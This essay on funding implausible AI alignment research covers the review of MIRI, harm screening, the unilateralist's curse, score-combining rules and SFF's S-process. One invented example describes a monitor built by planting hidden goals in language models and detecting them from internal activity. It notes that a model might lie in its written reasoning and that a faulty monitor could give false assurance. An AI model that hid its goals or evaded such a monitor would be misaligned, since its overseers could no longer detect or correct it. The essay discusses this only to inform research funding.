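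MIRI had also submitted a game theory paper that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy left the paper out because it did not meet the other criteria.

Before the reviews came in, Soares had forecast an 8% chance that an outside reviewer would call *Asymptotic Convergence* "good" and a 20% chance for *Inductive Coherence*. If valuable work of this kind gets a lukewarm or bad review 92% of the time, such a review is almost no evidence against the work. Even if worthless work always got such a review, receiving one would lower the odds that the work was valuable by only 8%.

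But an applicant has an interest in discounting criticism in advance, and some of these forecasts were poor. Soares gave *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it was the paper reviewers liked best. He also said he would be quite surprised if they found serious technical flaws. A funder that asks for such forecasts should ask how reviewers would react if the work were good and how they would react if it were not, because a review is informative only if those reactions would differ.

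One commenter was not persuaded by the complaint, arguing that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI an unusually patient hearing and that, if Dewey was still unconvinced after 100 hours, the most likely explanation was that the research was not very good. Soares thought his own explanations were partly to blame. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote up his understanding of MIRI's views, and Soares discovered many misunderstandings he had not noticed.

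Both may be partly right. MIRI helped choose the papers, and it had asked for logical induction to stay confidential. But having twelve reviewers cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample of papers, and the result that MIRI considered most impressive received almost no review. The misunderstandings would have been easier to fix early. A funder can ask a reviewer to summarise the applicant's argument in a paragraph and let the applicant correct the summary before the reviewer gives a verdict.

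### The renewal and what came later

In 2017 Dewey published his own account of the disagreement. He thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment work. Allowing for other alignment work lowered his estimate to about 10%.

He had several reasons for doubt. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, and he thought training AI to reason in ways people approve of was more promising. But he respected MIRI's researchers enough to think 1% would be far too low, and he wanted the work to continue at about its existing scale.

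A 10% chance of significantly helping to align advanced AI is large for research that reviewers had found unpromising. That figure applies only if the research reaches maturity, so it is not the chance that a particular grant would succeed. It is still much more useful to a funder than "strong reservations".

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to its write-up of the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement,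 because it had made more grants in the field.

The sceptical commenter had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and lost.

One enthusiastic review is weak evidence for such a change, and it is weaker the more people the funder asked. If each qualified researcher had a 10% chance of being very excited by a worthless result, a funder that consulted twelve would have a 72% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. This review is stronger evidence because Open Philanthropy had described the kind of reviewer it had previously been unable to find, and because the reviewer was judging a result that outside reviewers had not seen in 2016.

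Open Philanthropy gave another $2.65 million in 2019, when it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and $7.7 million in 2020. With the two earlier grants, its general support came to about $14.6 million.

Meanwhile, MIRI (2017) had begun exploring new research directions while continuing Agent Foundations. The new work was mostly confidential and aimed to find foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on today's machine learning methods. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

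Malo (2024) wrote as MIRI's chief executive, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

### Whether the reviewers were right

The 2020 announcement doesn't prove that the reviewers were right, because the project that failed was not the one they had reviewed. In the same update, MIRI listed two new theoretical frameworks for reasoning and agency as its most interesting public work that year. It also reported that a journal had published what appears to be a later version of *Optimal Predictors*, the draft that had divided the reviewers. Meeting a journal's standard doesn't establish that the work will make AI safer.

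Later events support the advisers' doubts about the agenda's relevance. The advisers thought it would be least useful if AI continued to develop through deep learning, and it has. Soares had hoped that basic research might help shift the field towards systems that people understand better, but no such shift has happened. This does not show that alignment is possible without the understanding MIRI was looking for.

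The record gives more evidence of the reviewers' judgement on narrow questions, and that evidence is mixed. They found a real gap in a proof, and Dewey thought they generally described the papers accurately. But they disagreed widely about how hard one result was, and one of them apparently overlooked an argument in the paper. Nobody can calculate how well their judgements predict outcomes from a single research agenda whose main claim is still untested. We also can't know what would have happened without the grants, or with larger ones in 2016.

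### When an applicant's reply should count

Before giving weight to a reply, the funder should ask how easily the applicant could have written it if the idea were wrong. Almost anyone can write that the reviewers failed to appreciate the approach, but it is much harder to repair a faulty proof to the satisfaction of the reviewer who found the fault.

Suppose an idea has a 3% chance of success after review, and that 60% of sound ideas but only 20% of unsound ones could produce such a repair. If the applicant produces one, the odds triple and the chance rises to about 8.5%. If the applicant only promises a fuller explanation later, and sound and unsound applicants would promise one equally often, the chance stays at 3%. Soares made several such promises in his reply. Open Philanthropy could follow them up, but had no reason to change its estimate until the explanations appeared.

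An applicant can also earn some trust by conceding points. Soares wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of one unfavourable review, which makes his firm rejection of other objections more credible. His agreement also confirms that the reviewed result was small.

Before deciding, the funder should send the applicant the objections, without the reviewers' names, and allow perhaps two weeks and one page for a reply. Each reviewer then reads the reply and gives a new probability. If a reviewer and the applicant still disagree about something an expert could check, another expert should check it. If the funder records the probabilities before and after each reply, it will eventually be able to tell whether replies improve its decisions or just reward good writers.

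Every applicant in the same position should have the same chance to reply, or the process will favour people who already know the staff. The Alignment Project could hardly have offered this for 800 applications, but it could have for the 101 on its shortlist and for a few early rejections that rested on one technical objection. When a review takes as much of an applicant's time as MIRI's did, the funder should pay for that time whatever it decides.

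### When reviewers share a premise

A reply will not help much if every reviewer starts from the same assumption about future AI. After Dewey published his account, one critic pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers either came from machine learning or favoured alignment methods based on it. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it, so he at least had not rejected it out of unfamiliarity.

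Reviewers who learned an assumption from the same teachers and papers provide little more evidence for it than one of them would alone. They can still give useful separate opinions about the rest of the proposal. To keep the two apart, the funder can estimate

chance of success = chance that the premise holds × chance of success if it holds.

This assumes that the idea cannot work if the premise is false. Open Philanthropy's review form came close to this approach by asking the advisers whether MIRI had identified a real obstacle to safe AI, and then how much the paper would help "assuming the obstacle is real". One adviser thought *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* was a meaningful step towards solving a problem that practical systems would probably not have.

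To estimate the first term, the funder needs opinions from people with different starting points, including at least one who accepts the premise but has no stake in the proposal. It should not just average the views of the two schools, because a premise may be widely shared for good reasons. The advisers' expectations about deep learning have held up well so far. Often the funder can leave the question open and check whether its decision would be the same for every reasonable answer.

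### An invented proposal, sorted

Suppose a team asks for £400,000 to build a monitor for language models. The team would plant hidden goals in some models, train a small neural network to detect them from the models' internal activity, and then use this network to look for goals that nobody had planted. Five reviewers call the proposal implausible, and each gives a main objection.

| Main objection | Kind | What the funder finds |
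|---|---|---|
| The proof that a model cannot hide from the monitor assumes that the model has stopped learning | Demonstrated error | The team proves a weaker claim for a monitor that it retrains regularly, and the reviewer accepts the new proof |
| In an earlier experiment, similar monitors failed on new models | Conflict with known results | The experimenters never retrained their monitors, so the result does not cover this plan |
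| Future AI will not represent its goals in a form that a small network can read | Disputed premise | Three other reviewers assume this too, and all four give the premise that goals will be readable a 10% chance |
| Nobody has shown that training on planted goals helps to find other goals | Lack of evidence | A £30,000 pilot could test this on existing models |
| A model could lie in its written reasoning | Misreading | The monitor does not read written reasoning, and the reviewer withdraws the objection |

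After the replies, the reviewers agree that the idea has a 20% chance of working if future AI's goals are readable. Two outside experts, one of them sympathetic to the premise, persuade the funder that the chance of readable goals could be as high as 30%. Overall, then, the idea has a 2% to 6% chance of working.

The funder values success at £20 million, thinks the team has an 80% chance of carrying out a sound idea, and could do £400,000 worth of good with the money elsewhere. It should make the grant if the idea has a 6% chance of being sound, but not if the chance is 2%, so the decision seems to depend on a premise that nobody can test yet.

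The pilot could solve this problem. Suppose a good result would raise the 20% to 40%, and a bad one would lower it to 5%. Those figures are consistent with the original 20% only if the pilot has about a 43% chance of a good result. The table shows the expected gain over spending the money elsewhere.

| | If readable goals have a 10% chance | If they have a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | £0 | £0 |
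| Fund the whole project now | −£80,000 | £560,000 |
| Run the pilot, then fund the project only if the result is good | £73,000 | £621,000 |

The pilot is the best choice in both columns, so the funder can pay for it without deciding whether the chance of readable goals is nearer 10% or 30%. If the pilot's result is bad, the funder should decline the full project even in the 30% column, because the expected value would then be only £240,000.

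## Screen for harm before accepting a long shot

Backing ideas that will probably fail makes sense only when the possible losses are limited, because one large success can then make up for many failures. In the example of the monitor, the funder itself could lose at most the £400,000 it spent. But the harm could be far greater than that if an AI company adopts the monitor, the monitor misses a hidden goal, and the company releases a model it would otherwise have held back.

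Funders use "risk" to mean both the chance that a project fails and the chance that it causes harm. The Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) allow applicants to propose "speculative, high-risk projects", meaning projects that may well fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* use "risk" for harmful consequences, such as helping someone build more dangerous systems, and treat feasibility as a separate criterion.

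To include harm in the earlier formula, let *r* be the chance that a grant causes serious harm and *H* the cost of that harm. The grant is then worth making when

*p* × *q* × *V* − *r* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a £500,000 grant has a 4% chance of producing £20 million of value, and the money would do £500,000 worth of good elsewhere. If the grant carries no risk of harm, its expected value is £300,000 more than the alternative's. If it also has a 1% chance of doing £50 million of damage, its expected value is £200,000 less.

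The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) backs long shots and likens its approach to venture capital. But its *Our grantmaking process* points out that an investor's worst result is usually a return of zero, while a bad grant can do harm. In a comment on Linch's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Austin, from the funding platform Manifund, doubted that this difference should matter much. He imagined 100 grants, where one gains 1,000 units of value, four lose 100 each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them gains 600. If instead two gain 1,000 each and three lose 1,000 each, funding all of them loses 1,000, and careful screening matters a great deal. Austin thought the first case was more realistic, but said this was only an intuition.

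### How a grant can cost more than its budget

A grant can speed up dangerous capabilities. ARM Fund is particularly concerned about this because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Linch, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes an application that had several endorsements, but that the fund's managers could not distinguish from ordinary work on making AI more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a similar problem because an AI system that understands others better can also deceive them better. It therefore favours research that advances cooperation more than it advances abilities with harmful uses.

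Sometimes a funder expects this harm and goes ahead. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy planned to fund better measurements of what language models can do. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, partly by attracting investment, but thought it would do more good than harm by showing people how fast AI was advancing and when to take precautions. Open Philanthropy later reported that testers had used several of the resulting benchmarks on leading models before the models were released. It is much harder to find out whether the benchmarks also sped up AI.

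People can carry skills from safety-related work into companies that speed up AI. According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, and then left to lead Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. This does not show that grant money paid for Mechanize, and reviewers of Epoch's research proposals would probably not have predicted his move.

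A grant can also give false assurance about a system's safety. ARM Fund tries to avoid work that could easily make dangerous AI look safe, which it calls "safety-washing". Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations warned that current tests may not be mature enough for the decisions that governments and companies want to base on them. It required that a low score on any new test reflect poor real-world performance, because otherwise a dangerous model could score badly and seem harmless.

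Implausibility affects these two harms differently. A project usually has to succeed to speed up AI, so an implausible one is less likely to cause that harm. False assurance occurs when people believe in a safety method that doesn't work, so doubts about a method are a reason to ask who would rely on it.

Finally, a grant can tie up scarce researchers and computing power. It is better to count this as part of *C*, the value of what the same resources would achieve elsewhere. Suppose a £500,000 grant also occupies two specialists who would otherwise have produced £700,000 of value. *C* rises to £1.2 million, and at a 4% chance of success, the project must be worth £30 million if it succeeds, instead of £12.5 million, to justify the grant. That may be a good reason to decline, but it should not override every other consideration.

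### When any one funder can say yes

Even a careful funder may misjudge harm, and the danger grows when several funders judge the same proposal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why:

1. Several funders consider a project that would do more harm than good. All of them want to do good.
2. Each estimates the project's value independently, and is as likely to guess too high as too low.
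3. Each funds the project if its own estimate is above zero.
4. The project goes ahead if even one funder says yes, so the most optimistic estimate decides.

If each of *N* funders has a chance *e* of wrongly approving the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*. With five funders and a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table compares this chance with the chance under a rule that requires a majority of funders to approve.

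| Number of funders | Harmful project goes ahead if any one can fund it | If a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

Auctions have the same problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A champion rule can also recreate the problem inside a single funder.

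These figures assume that the funders make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same adviser, the chance would stay at 10%. For alignment funders, the chance is probably somewhere in between, since they know many of the same experts.

The same arithmetic helps good long shots. If each of five funders has only a 10% chance of recognising a good but strange idea, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. If the grant is all that can be lost, a funder that is too optimistic wastes only its own money. The case for holding back is much stronger when other people would bear the loss.

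### Ways to lower the chance of a harmful grant

A funder can allow for the curse without consulting anyone by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before funding it. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues assume that good and bad projects are equally common and that funders' errors are about as large as the real differences between projects. A lone funder should then approve anything it rates above zero. With two funders, each should approve only projects it rates at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four funders, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

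A funder can also ask what it would mean if nobody else wanted to fund the project. Suppose half of all such projects are harmful, and each of five funders can tell which with 75% accuracy. If one funder thinks a project is good and the other four think it is harmful, it has a 1 in 28 chance of being good. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses this reasoning to argue that the curse affects only funders who act on their own impressions without considering what others must think. But if every funder holds back for this reason, holding back no longer reveals what any of them thought of the project.

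Other funders may have declined an implausible proposal simply because they expected it to fail, not because they thought it could do harm. The funder therefore needs to ask them why they declined, but often doesn't. Linch reports that several donors had backed projects because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would also back them, only more slowly, when the fund had already rejected some of those projects.

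Linch says the fund rarely publishes its objections because they may include private information, take too long to write up, discourage applicants or lead other funders to copy the fund's decision. Linch would privately tell another funder about serious concerns over an applicant's conduct, or about a specialist's opinion that the other funder might lack, but not merely that a proposal missed the fund's bar. This is sensible because it warns other funders of possible harm and leaves them free to judge an unusual idea for themselves.

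One commenter objected that private warnings can spread subjective judgements that nobody has properly checked. Linch's own examples include a mistaken worry about an applicant's history. Another funder supported the applicant, apparently without the same checks, and none of the feared problems appeared. Funders should therefore share their evidence as well as their conclusion, and let the applicant respond where confidentiality allows.

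Before launching the 2023 programme, Cotra tried a more formal check, described in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023). Cotra asked 47 experienced people working on AI risk whether the programme would do more good than harm, ignoring what else the money could buy. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 non-respondents had been opposed, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18.

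But Cotra chose the respondents and told them "I want to launch" the programme, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder in their field. Some may have been reluctant to object, so someone with no stake in the decision should run such surveys. A single vote also leaves out important details. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but he thought that funding a $5 million run to train a leading language model on many games would be bad, and that smaller runs costing under $1 million would probably do good.

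Funders can also agree in advance to accept a majority's decision about harm. A funder that loses the vote can keep its opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their example is a group of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

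### What deference can suppress

One objection is that many good ideas began with people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history may not favour their principle, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority, which is probably weaker in science today.

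*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone already face many obstacles, including pressure to conform and the loss of funding. It also argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks in most areas, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm instead of appealing to a general principle.

This objection to deferring to other funders is persuasive for implausible research, because most funders will decline such a proposal and a funder that deferred to their verdicts would almost never support one. It is less persuasive when the possible harm is large and hard to reverse, because a later success elsewhere cannot undo that harm. A funder can answer much of the objection by deferring to others only about harm, and only when they can say what the harm would be.

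### When a claim of harm should block a grant

Funders should therefore weigh doubts about success against the value of success, but let a well-supported claim of serious harm block the grant. Small or reversible harms can go into the formula as *r* × *H*. The formula is less useful for catastrophic harm, because nobody can estimate *r* or *H* well, and the funder most enthusiastic about a project is likely to set both too low.

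A separate reviewer should judge each proposal's potential for harm without seeing its merit scores. Scientific journals did something similar in the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a group of journals agreed to screen for papers especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them.

Without this separation, some reviewers' enthusiasm can outweigh another's warning. ARM Fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves those that average above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. If four managers gave +5 and a fifth gave −5 because of a serious danger, the average would be 3, enough to pass a threshold of 2.5. The managers would presumably discuss such a case, but the scoring rule does not require it. The fund then has approved grants checked further, mainly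 on matters outside its managers' expertise, such as charity law.

A reviewer who wants to block a grant should explain in writing how the project would lead to harm, what evidence supports each step, how much harm the grant would add to what would happen anyway, and whether a change to the project would prevent it. The applicant should then have a chance to answer or propose a change. If the claim still stands, the funder should decline the proposal, however valuable success would be.

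Giving every reviewer an unconditional veto would block too many harmless projects. If each of five reviewers independently had a 10% chance of seeing serious harm in a harmless project, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Requiring two reviewers to independently agree that a project is harmful would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 1%. But if each would recognise 80% of harmful projects, the two together would stop only 64%. The second reviewer should therefore check the first one's evidence instead of starting again.

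### Doubts about success presented as claims of harm

Once a claim of harm can block a grant, reviewers who only think an idea will fail have a reason to call it harmful, and they may do so sincerely. A reviewer who writes "This would mislead the field" may mean that companies would trust a faulty monitor, or only that the results will probably be disappointing.

The funder can ask the reviewer to describe the harm in three situations:

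| Claim | The project works | It fails and everyone knows | It fails but people believe it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will help companies build more dangerous models" | Harm | Little harm | Little harm |
| "It will give false assurance" | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| "It will set the field back" | No harm | Wasted time and money | Wasted time and money, until someone finds the fault |

The third claim is a doubt about success, and the funder should weigh it like any other. If the reviewer can say who would act on the mistaken result and what damage would follow, the claim becomes one of false assurance. The funder then needs to know whether anyone is likely to rely on the method before a test exposes the fault. This may be unlikely for a theorem about simplified models that no company can yet use, but it may well happen with a monitor that a company plans to install next year.

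The funder can also ask whether the reviewer would object to a conventional project with the same side effects. If a reviewer says that publishing a strange training method would speed up AI, but wouldn't object to publishing a familiar one that improves models just as much, the reviewer is probably objecting to the strangeness. The funder should be wary if a reviewer first mentions harm after the applicant has answered a technical criticism, though a late warning can still be correct.

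The funder can compare each reviewer's harm ratings with their estimates of success across many proposals. If a reviewer's harm ratings rise whenever their estimates of success fall, even for projects that nobody would rely on, the reviewer is probably counting the same doubt twice.

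## Choose a rule for combining divided reviews

Some reviewers may be enthusiastic about a proposal that passes the harm check while others find it implausible. The funder then needs a rule for combining their scores into one decision, and the choice of rule can determine whether the proposal is funded.

Suppose four reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is best, and the funder can afford only one. Proposal A scores 6, 6, 6 and 6. Proposal B scores 9, 9, 3 and 2, because two reviewers think it could be the best project in the round and the other two expect its central idea to fail.

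| Rule | A | B | The funder picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.75 | A |
| Median (halfway between the middle two scores) | 6 | 6 | A tie |
| Highest score | 6 | 9 | B |
| Mean plus a bonus for spread | 6 | 6.8 | B |
| Champion rule: one reviewer gives a 9 and argues for the proposal | No champion | Two possible champions | B |

The bonus here is 0.1 points per point of variance (the average squared distance between the scores and their mean). B's variance is 10.7, so its bonus is about 1.1 points. B would still win with a quarter of that bonus.

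Part of the difficulty is that a 9 can stand for a project worth slightly more than a 6 or for one worth twenty times as much, and the mean score is the same either way. If a 6 means £1 million of expected value and the low scores mean no value, then A is worth £1 million on average. B is worth £10 million on average if a 9 means £20 million, but only £750,000 if a 9 means £1.5 million, which makes A the better choice. A funder that asks each reviewer for the chance of success and the value of success can multiply the two, average the results across reviewers, and may need no special rule for long shots. But one reviewer's wild overestimate would then dominate the average, so somebody has to check the largest figures.

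### How biomedical researchers treat disagreement

In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked scientists who had won NIH grants how they would use divided scores. The NIH ranks proposals mainly by their average score.

In the main experiment, 313 researchers each ranked the projects in four sets of four by how much they wanted to fund them. Each project had a title and abstract from a real NIH grant and 30 invented reviewer scores, shown with their average and a measure of their spread. Carson and colleagues varied the scores at random so they could separate the effect of spread from the effect of the average.

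The researchers cared mostly about the average score, but they also liked disagreement among reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower for one more point of variance, the rate in the table above. In standardised terms, spread mattered about a tenth as much as the average. The researchers also preferred projects with a few unusually high scores, but they still favoured spread after Carson and colleagues controlled for that preference.

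There is less evidence about proposals like B, whose scores form two separate clusters. Researchers favored projects with high-variance scores but showed no additional preference for those with two clusters, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate preference for or against them.

Researchers working closer to a project's topic gave the spread of reviewers' scores about 16% as much weight as the average score, while those far from the topic gave the spread almost none. Specialists may therefore judge proposals in their own area harshly, as they did at the medical school, and still be willing to back one that divides their colleagues.

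The budget also affected how researchers treated divided proposals. In a second experiment, 250 other researchers chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project whose scores were more scattered than those of the projects they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, the spread of scores had little effect on their choice. A funder that wants to protect divided proposals should therefore decide how to do so before it knows whether its budget will shrink.

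Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores, including some from simulated NIH reviews. Depending on how many projects a funder could afford, about 4% to 6% of the funded projects would change, or around 10% with the specialists' preferences. In a round of 60 grants, two to six would be different.

None of this shows that scattered scores predict success, because nobody tracked how the projects turned out. The experiment measured what scientists want, and only about 9% of those contacted completed it. At the medical school, disagreement among reviewers did not distinguish the novel proposals from the others.

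Most funders also have far fewer than 30 scores to work with. If reviewers' scores vary by about two points for no good reason, the variance of four scores will fluctuate enough to move the bonus by roughly a third of a point, which is more than the gap between the means of A and B. The bonus can even reward a hostile review, since scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1 come out slightly higher under this formula than 9, 9, 9 and 2. Carson and colleagues suggest the simpler approximation of using variance only to break ties, and the evidence doesn't seem to justify giving it much more weight.

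### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund avoids a single combined score altogether. It recommends grants mostly to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and its rounds have grown from about $2 million in late 2019, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, to $34 million in 2025. It calls its method the S-process, where S stands for simulation. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* gives a short outline, and the fund's announcements of past rounds fill in the rest:

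1. The funders agree on a group of four to twelve "recommenders", who read the applications.
2. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. This is a marginal value function.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and redraw their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
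5. Software simulates the grants. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn a little of one recommender's money goes wherever that recommender's curves say the next dollar would do most good.
6. The funder looks at the result, can adjust it, and has the final say.

Suppose one recommender rates the first dollar for B at 10 and the first dollar for A at 6, and both ratings fall in a straight line to zero at $200,000. If the recommender directs $160,000, the first $80,000 goes to B, where its rating has fallen to 6, the same as A's. The software then divides the rest so that the next dollar is rated equally for both, which gives B $110,000 and A $50,000 in total. If a colleague had already given A $50,000, this recommender would give B about $129,000 and add about $31,000 to A.

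A recommender who thinks B is hopeless draws a flat line at zero. This keeps the recommender's own money away from B but doesn't reduce what others give it, whereas a score of 2 would have lowered B's average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intended this. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process meant to favour what at least one recommender is excited about over what every recommender likes.

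The curves can't rise, so a recommender can't express that a research project's second $100,000 is worth more than its first, even though half the money an experiment needs may buy nothing. Useless and harmful projects are also both valued at zero, which is another reason to screen for harm separately.

### What the latest rounds show

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had six recommenders in its Main Track and three in each of its freedom and fairness tracks. It also averaged everyone's curves to create an artificial recommender. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the amounts recommended in each part of the process, so outsiders can see which grants depended on a few people. The table gives four examples, in thousands of dollars.

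| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| PIBBSS, which supports unconventional research on AI | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |

Almost all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, which had three recommenders. This probably reflects a champion rule, but the average recommender's allocation of zero is weaker evidence for that than it seems. The average recommender takes turns like the others, so once the Freedom Track had provided more than $1.5 million, other applicants may have ranked higher for the average recommender's next dollar. About $1.4 million of MIRI's total was also a promise to match other people's donations, and the software boosted applicants that accepted such promises.

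The average recommender directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million, or about 10%. In 2024 it directed about 9% of $19 million, based on Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Tallinn therefore allocated some money by the group's average opinion but most of it by individual recommenders' judgments. These grants support whole organisations, which have track records, so the results are weak evidence of whether the S-process picks good individual research proposals.

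The curves cover more money than the Survival and Flourishing Fund has, so it can also show what it would do with a larger budget. After the 2025 round, it reran the simulation with another $5 million and published the extra recommendations for other donors (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*). A funder with a simple ranking can name the next proposal on its list, but it can't easily tell a donor how much more to give each one.

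For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, some of it through three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

### Recommenders' complaints

Zach, a recommender in the 2026 round, argued in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the basic idea was attractive but the fund had carried it out badly. The fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, which Zach found too little even for the required tasks. The applications were so long that Zach probably read none in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

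The most serious complaint for anyone copying the method is that recommenders' curves did not always match their beliefs. One experienced recommender drew curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed them after Zach objected. Zach suspected that other errors were harder to spot. Unlike a reviewer giving a numerical score, who at least knows the number, a recommender may not realise what grants their curves imply.

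The head of the organisation that runs the process replied with several corrections. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but only had to form opinions on 50, and they did divide up the detailed work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who had served in four rounds, accepted Zach's specific criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* but still thought well of the process overall. He thought the number of applications had outgrown the time available, and that nobody could keep track of 200 at once.

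Oliver Habryka, who helped design the S-process, told Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that it made no sense to ask every recommender to look at every application. Habryka also said that a recommender can game the system by giving a low rank to an organisation that others are sure to fund, which saves money for personal favourites. The funder guards against this by going last, examining the recommenders' reasoning, and giving less money to anyone who seems to be doing it.

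Habryka has since launched *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that uses a version of the S-process and changes both of these things. Evaluators can specialise, and funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This should make them less tempted to wait for someone else to pay.

### Speculation grants

The S-process takes months, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets trusted individuals approve faster grants on their own. In an early announcement, the fund said it had about 20 of these "speculation grantors", who shared a budget of roughly $10 million. The fund later adjusts each person's budget according to how highly their grants are valued in the next full round. In April and May 2026, speculation grantors approved more than $8 million.

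This is a champion rule that takes each grantor's record into account. Grantors get more money to give away when later recommenders admire the projects they backed, and less when the recommenders don't. Because the reward depends on the recommenders' opinions rather than on what the research eventually achieves, a grantor who privately believes in a strange idea has a reason to pass it over if the next recommenders will probably dislike it. The Alignment Project's sponsors had a similar incentive when they drew up their shortlist.

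An individual grantor and the group of recommenders sometimes disagree sharply. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University received a $480,000 speculation grant, but the recommenders in the full round then recommended only $32,000. The laboratory kept the larger sum. Either the grantor or the recommenders had made a mistake, and only the laboratory's results could show which.

One reader of the fund's announcement pointed out that if the later valuation can't fall below zero, a grantor gains from a project with a 10% chance of being brilliant even if it would probably do serious damage, because the grantor isn't penalized for the damage. Any funder that rewards its champions should also count harm from the projects they backed against them.

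An application also needs one of these grants to be sure of consideration in the main process, and more than 95% of those evaluated in past rounds had one. A strange proposal therefore needs one early supporter before the recommenders have to consider it, although a recommender can add an application directly. Organisers can also close this route. According to Habryka, the fund stopped making speculation grants to advocacy organisations in 2026, which delayed money that about 25 of them had expected.

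### Golden tickets and advocates

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal whatever the others think. The main example is the Villum Experiment, a programme for unconventional ideas in science and engineering run by Denmark's Villum Foundation. Its reviewers do not see applicants' names, and a reviewer can use a golden ticket to pick a favourite. Under this rule, either of B's supporters could get it funded, while A would depend on its scores.

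Advocates of tickets often argue that one bad review counts too heavily under ordinary rules. Carson and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jerrim and de Vries in which a single negative review cut the chance of funding for an otherwise highly rated proposal from about 55% to 25%. But the researchers in Carson and colleagues' own experiment did not overreact to low scores. Replacing a 5 with a 1 reduced a project's chance of selection by about as much as replacing a 5 with a 9 raised it. A low score may hurt a proposal mainly because so few proposals get funded that one 2 among four scores is enough to pull a good average below the cutoff.

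To find out whether tickets work, the funder would need to compare three groups: proposals that won through a ticket, proposals that won on their scores at about the same time, and proposals that narrowly failed to win either way. A list of successful ticket projects would not be enough, because some projects chosen by average score succeed too. People who don't know how each proposal was chosen should judge the results. For alignment, the comparison would take many years unless experts had a standard of success they could apply sooner.

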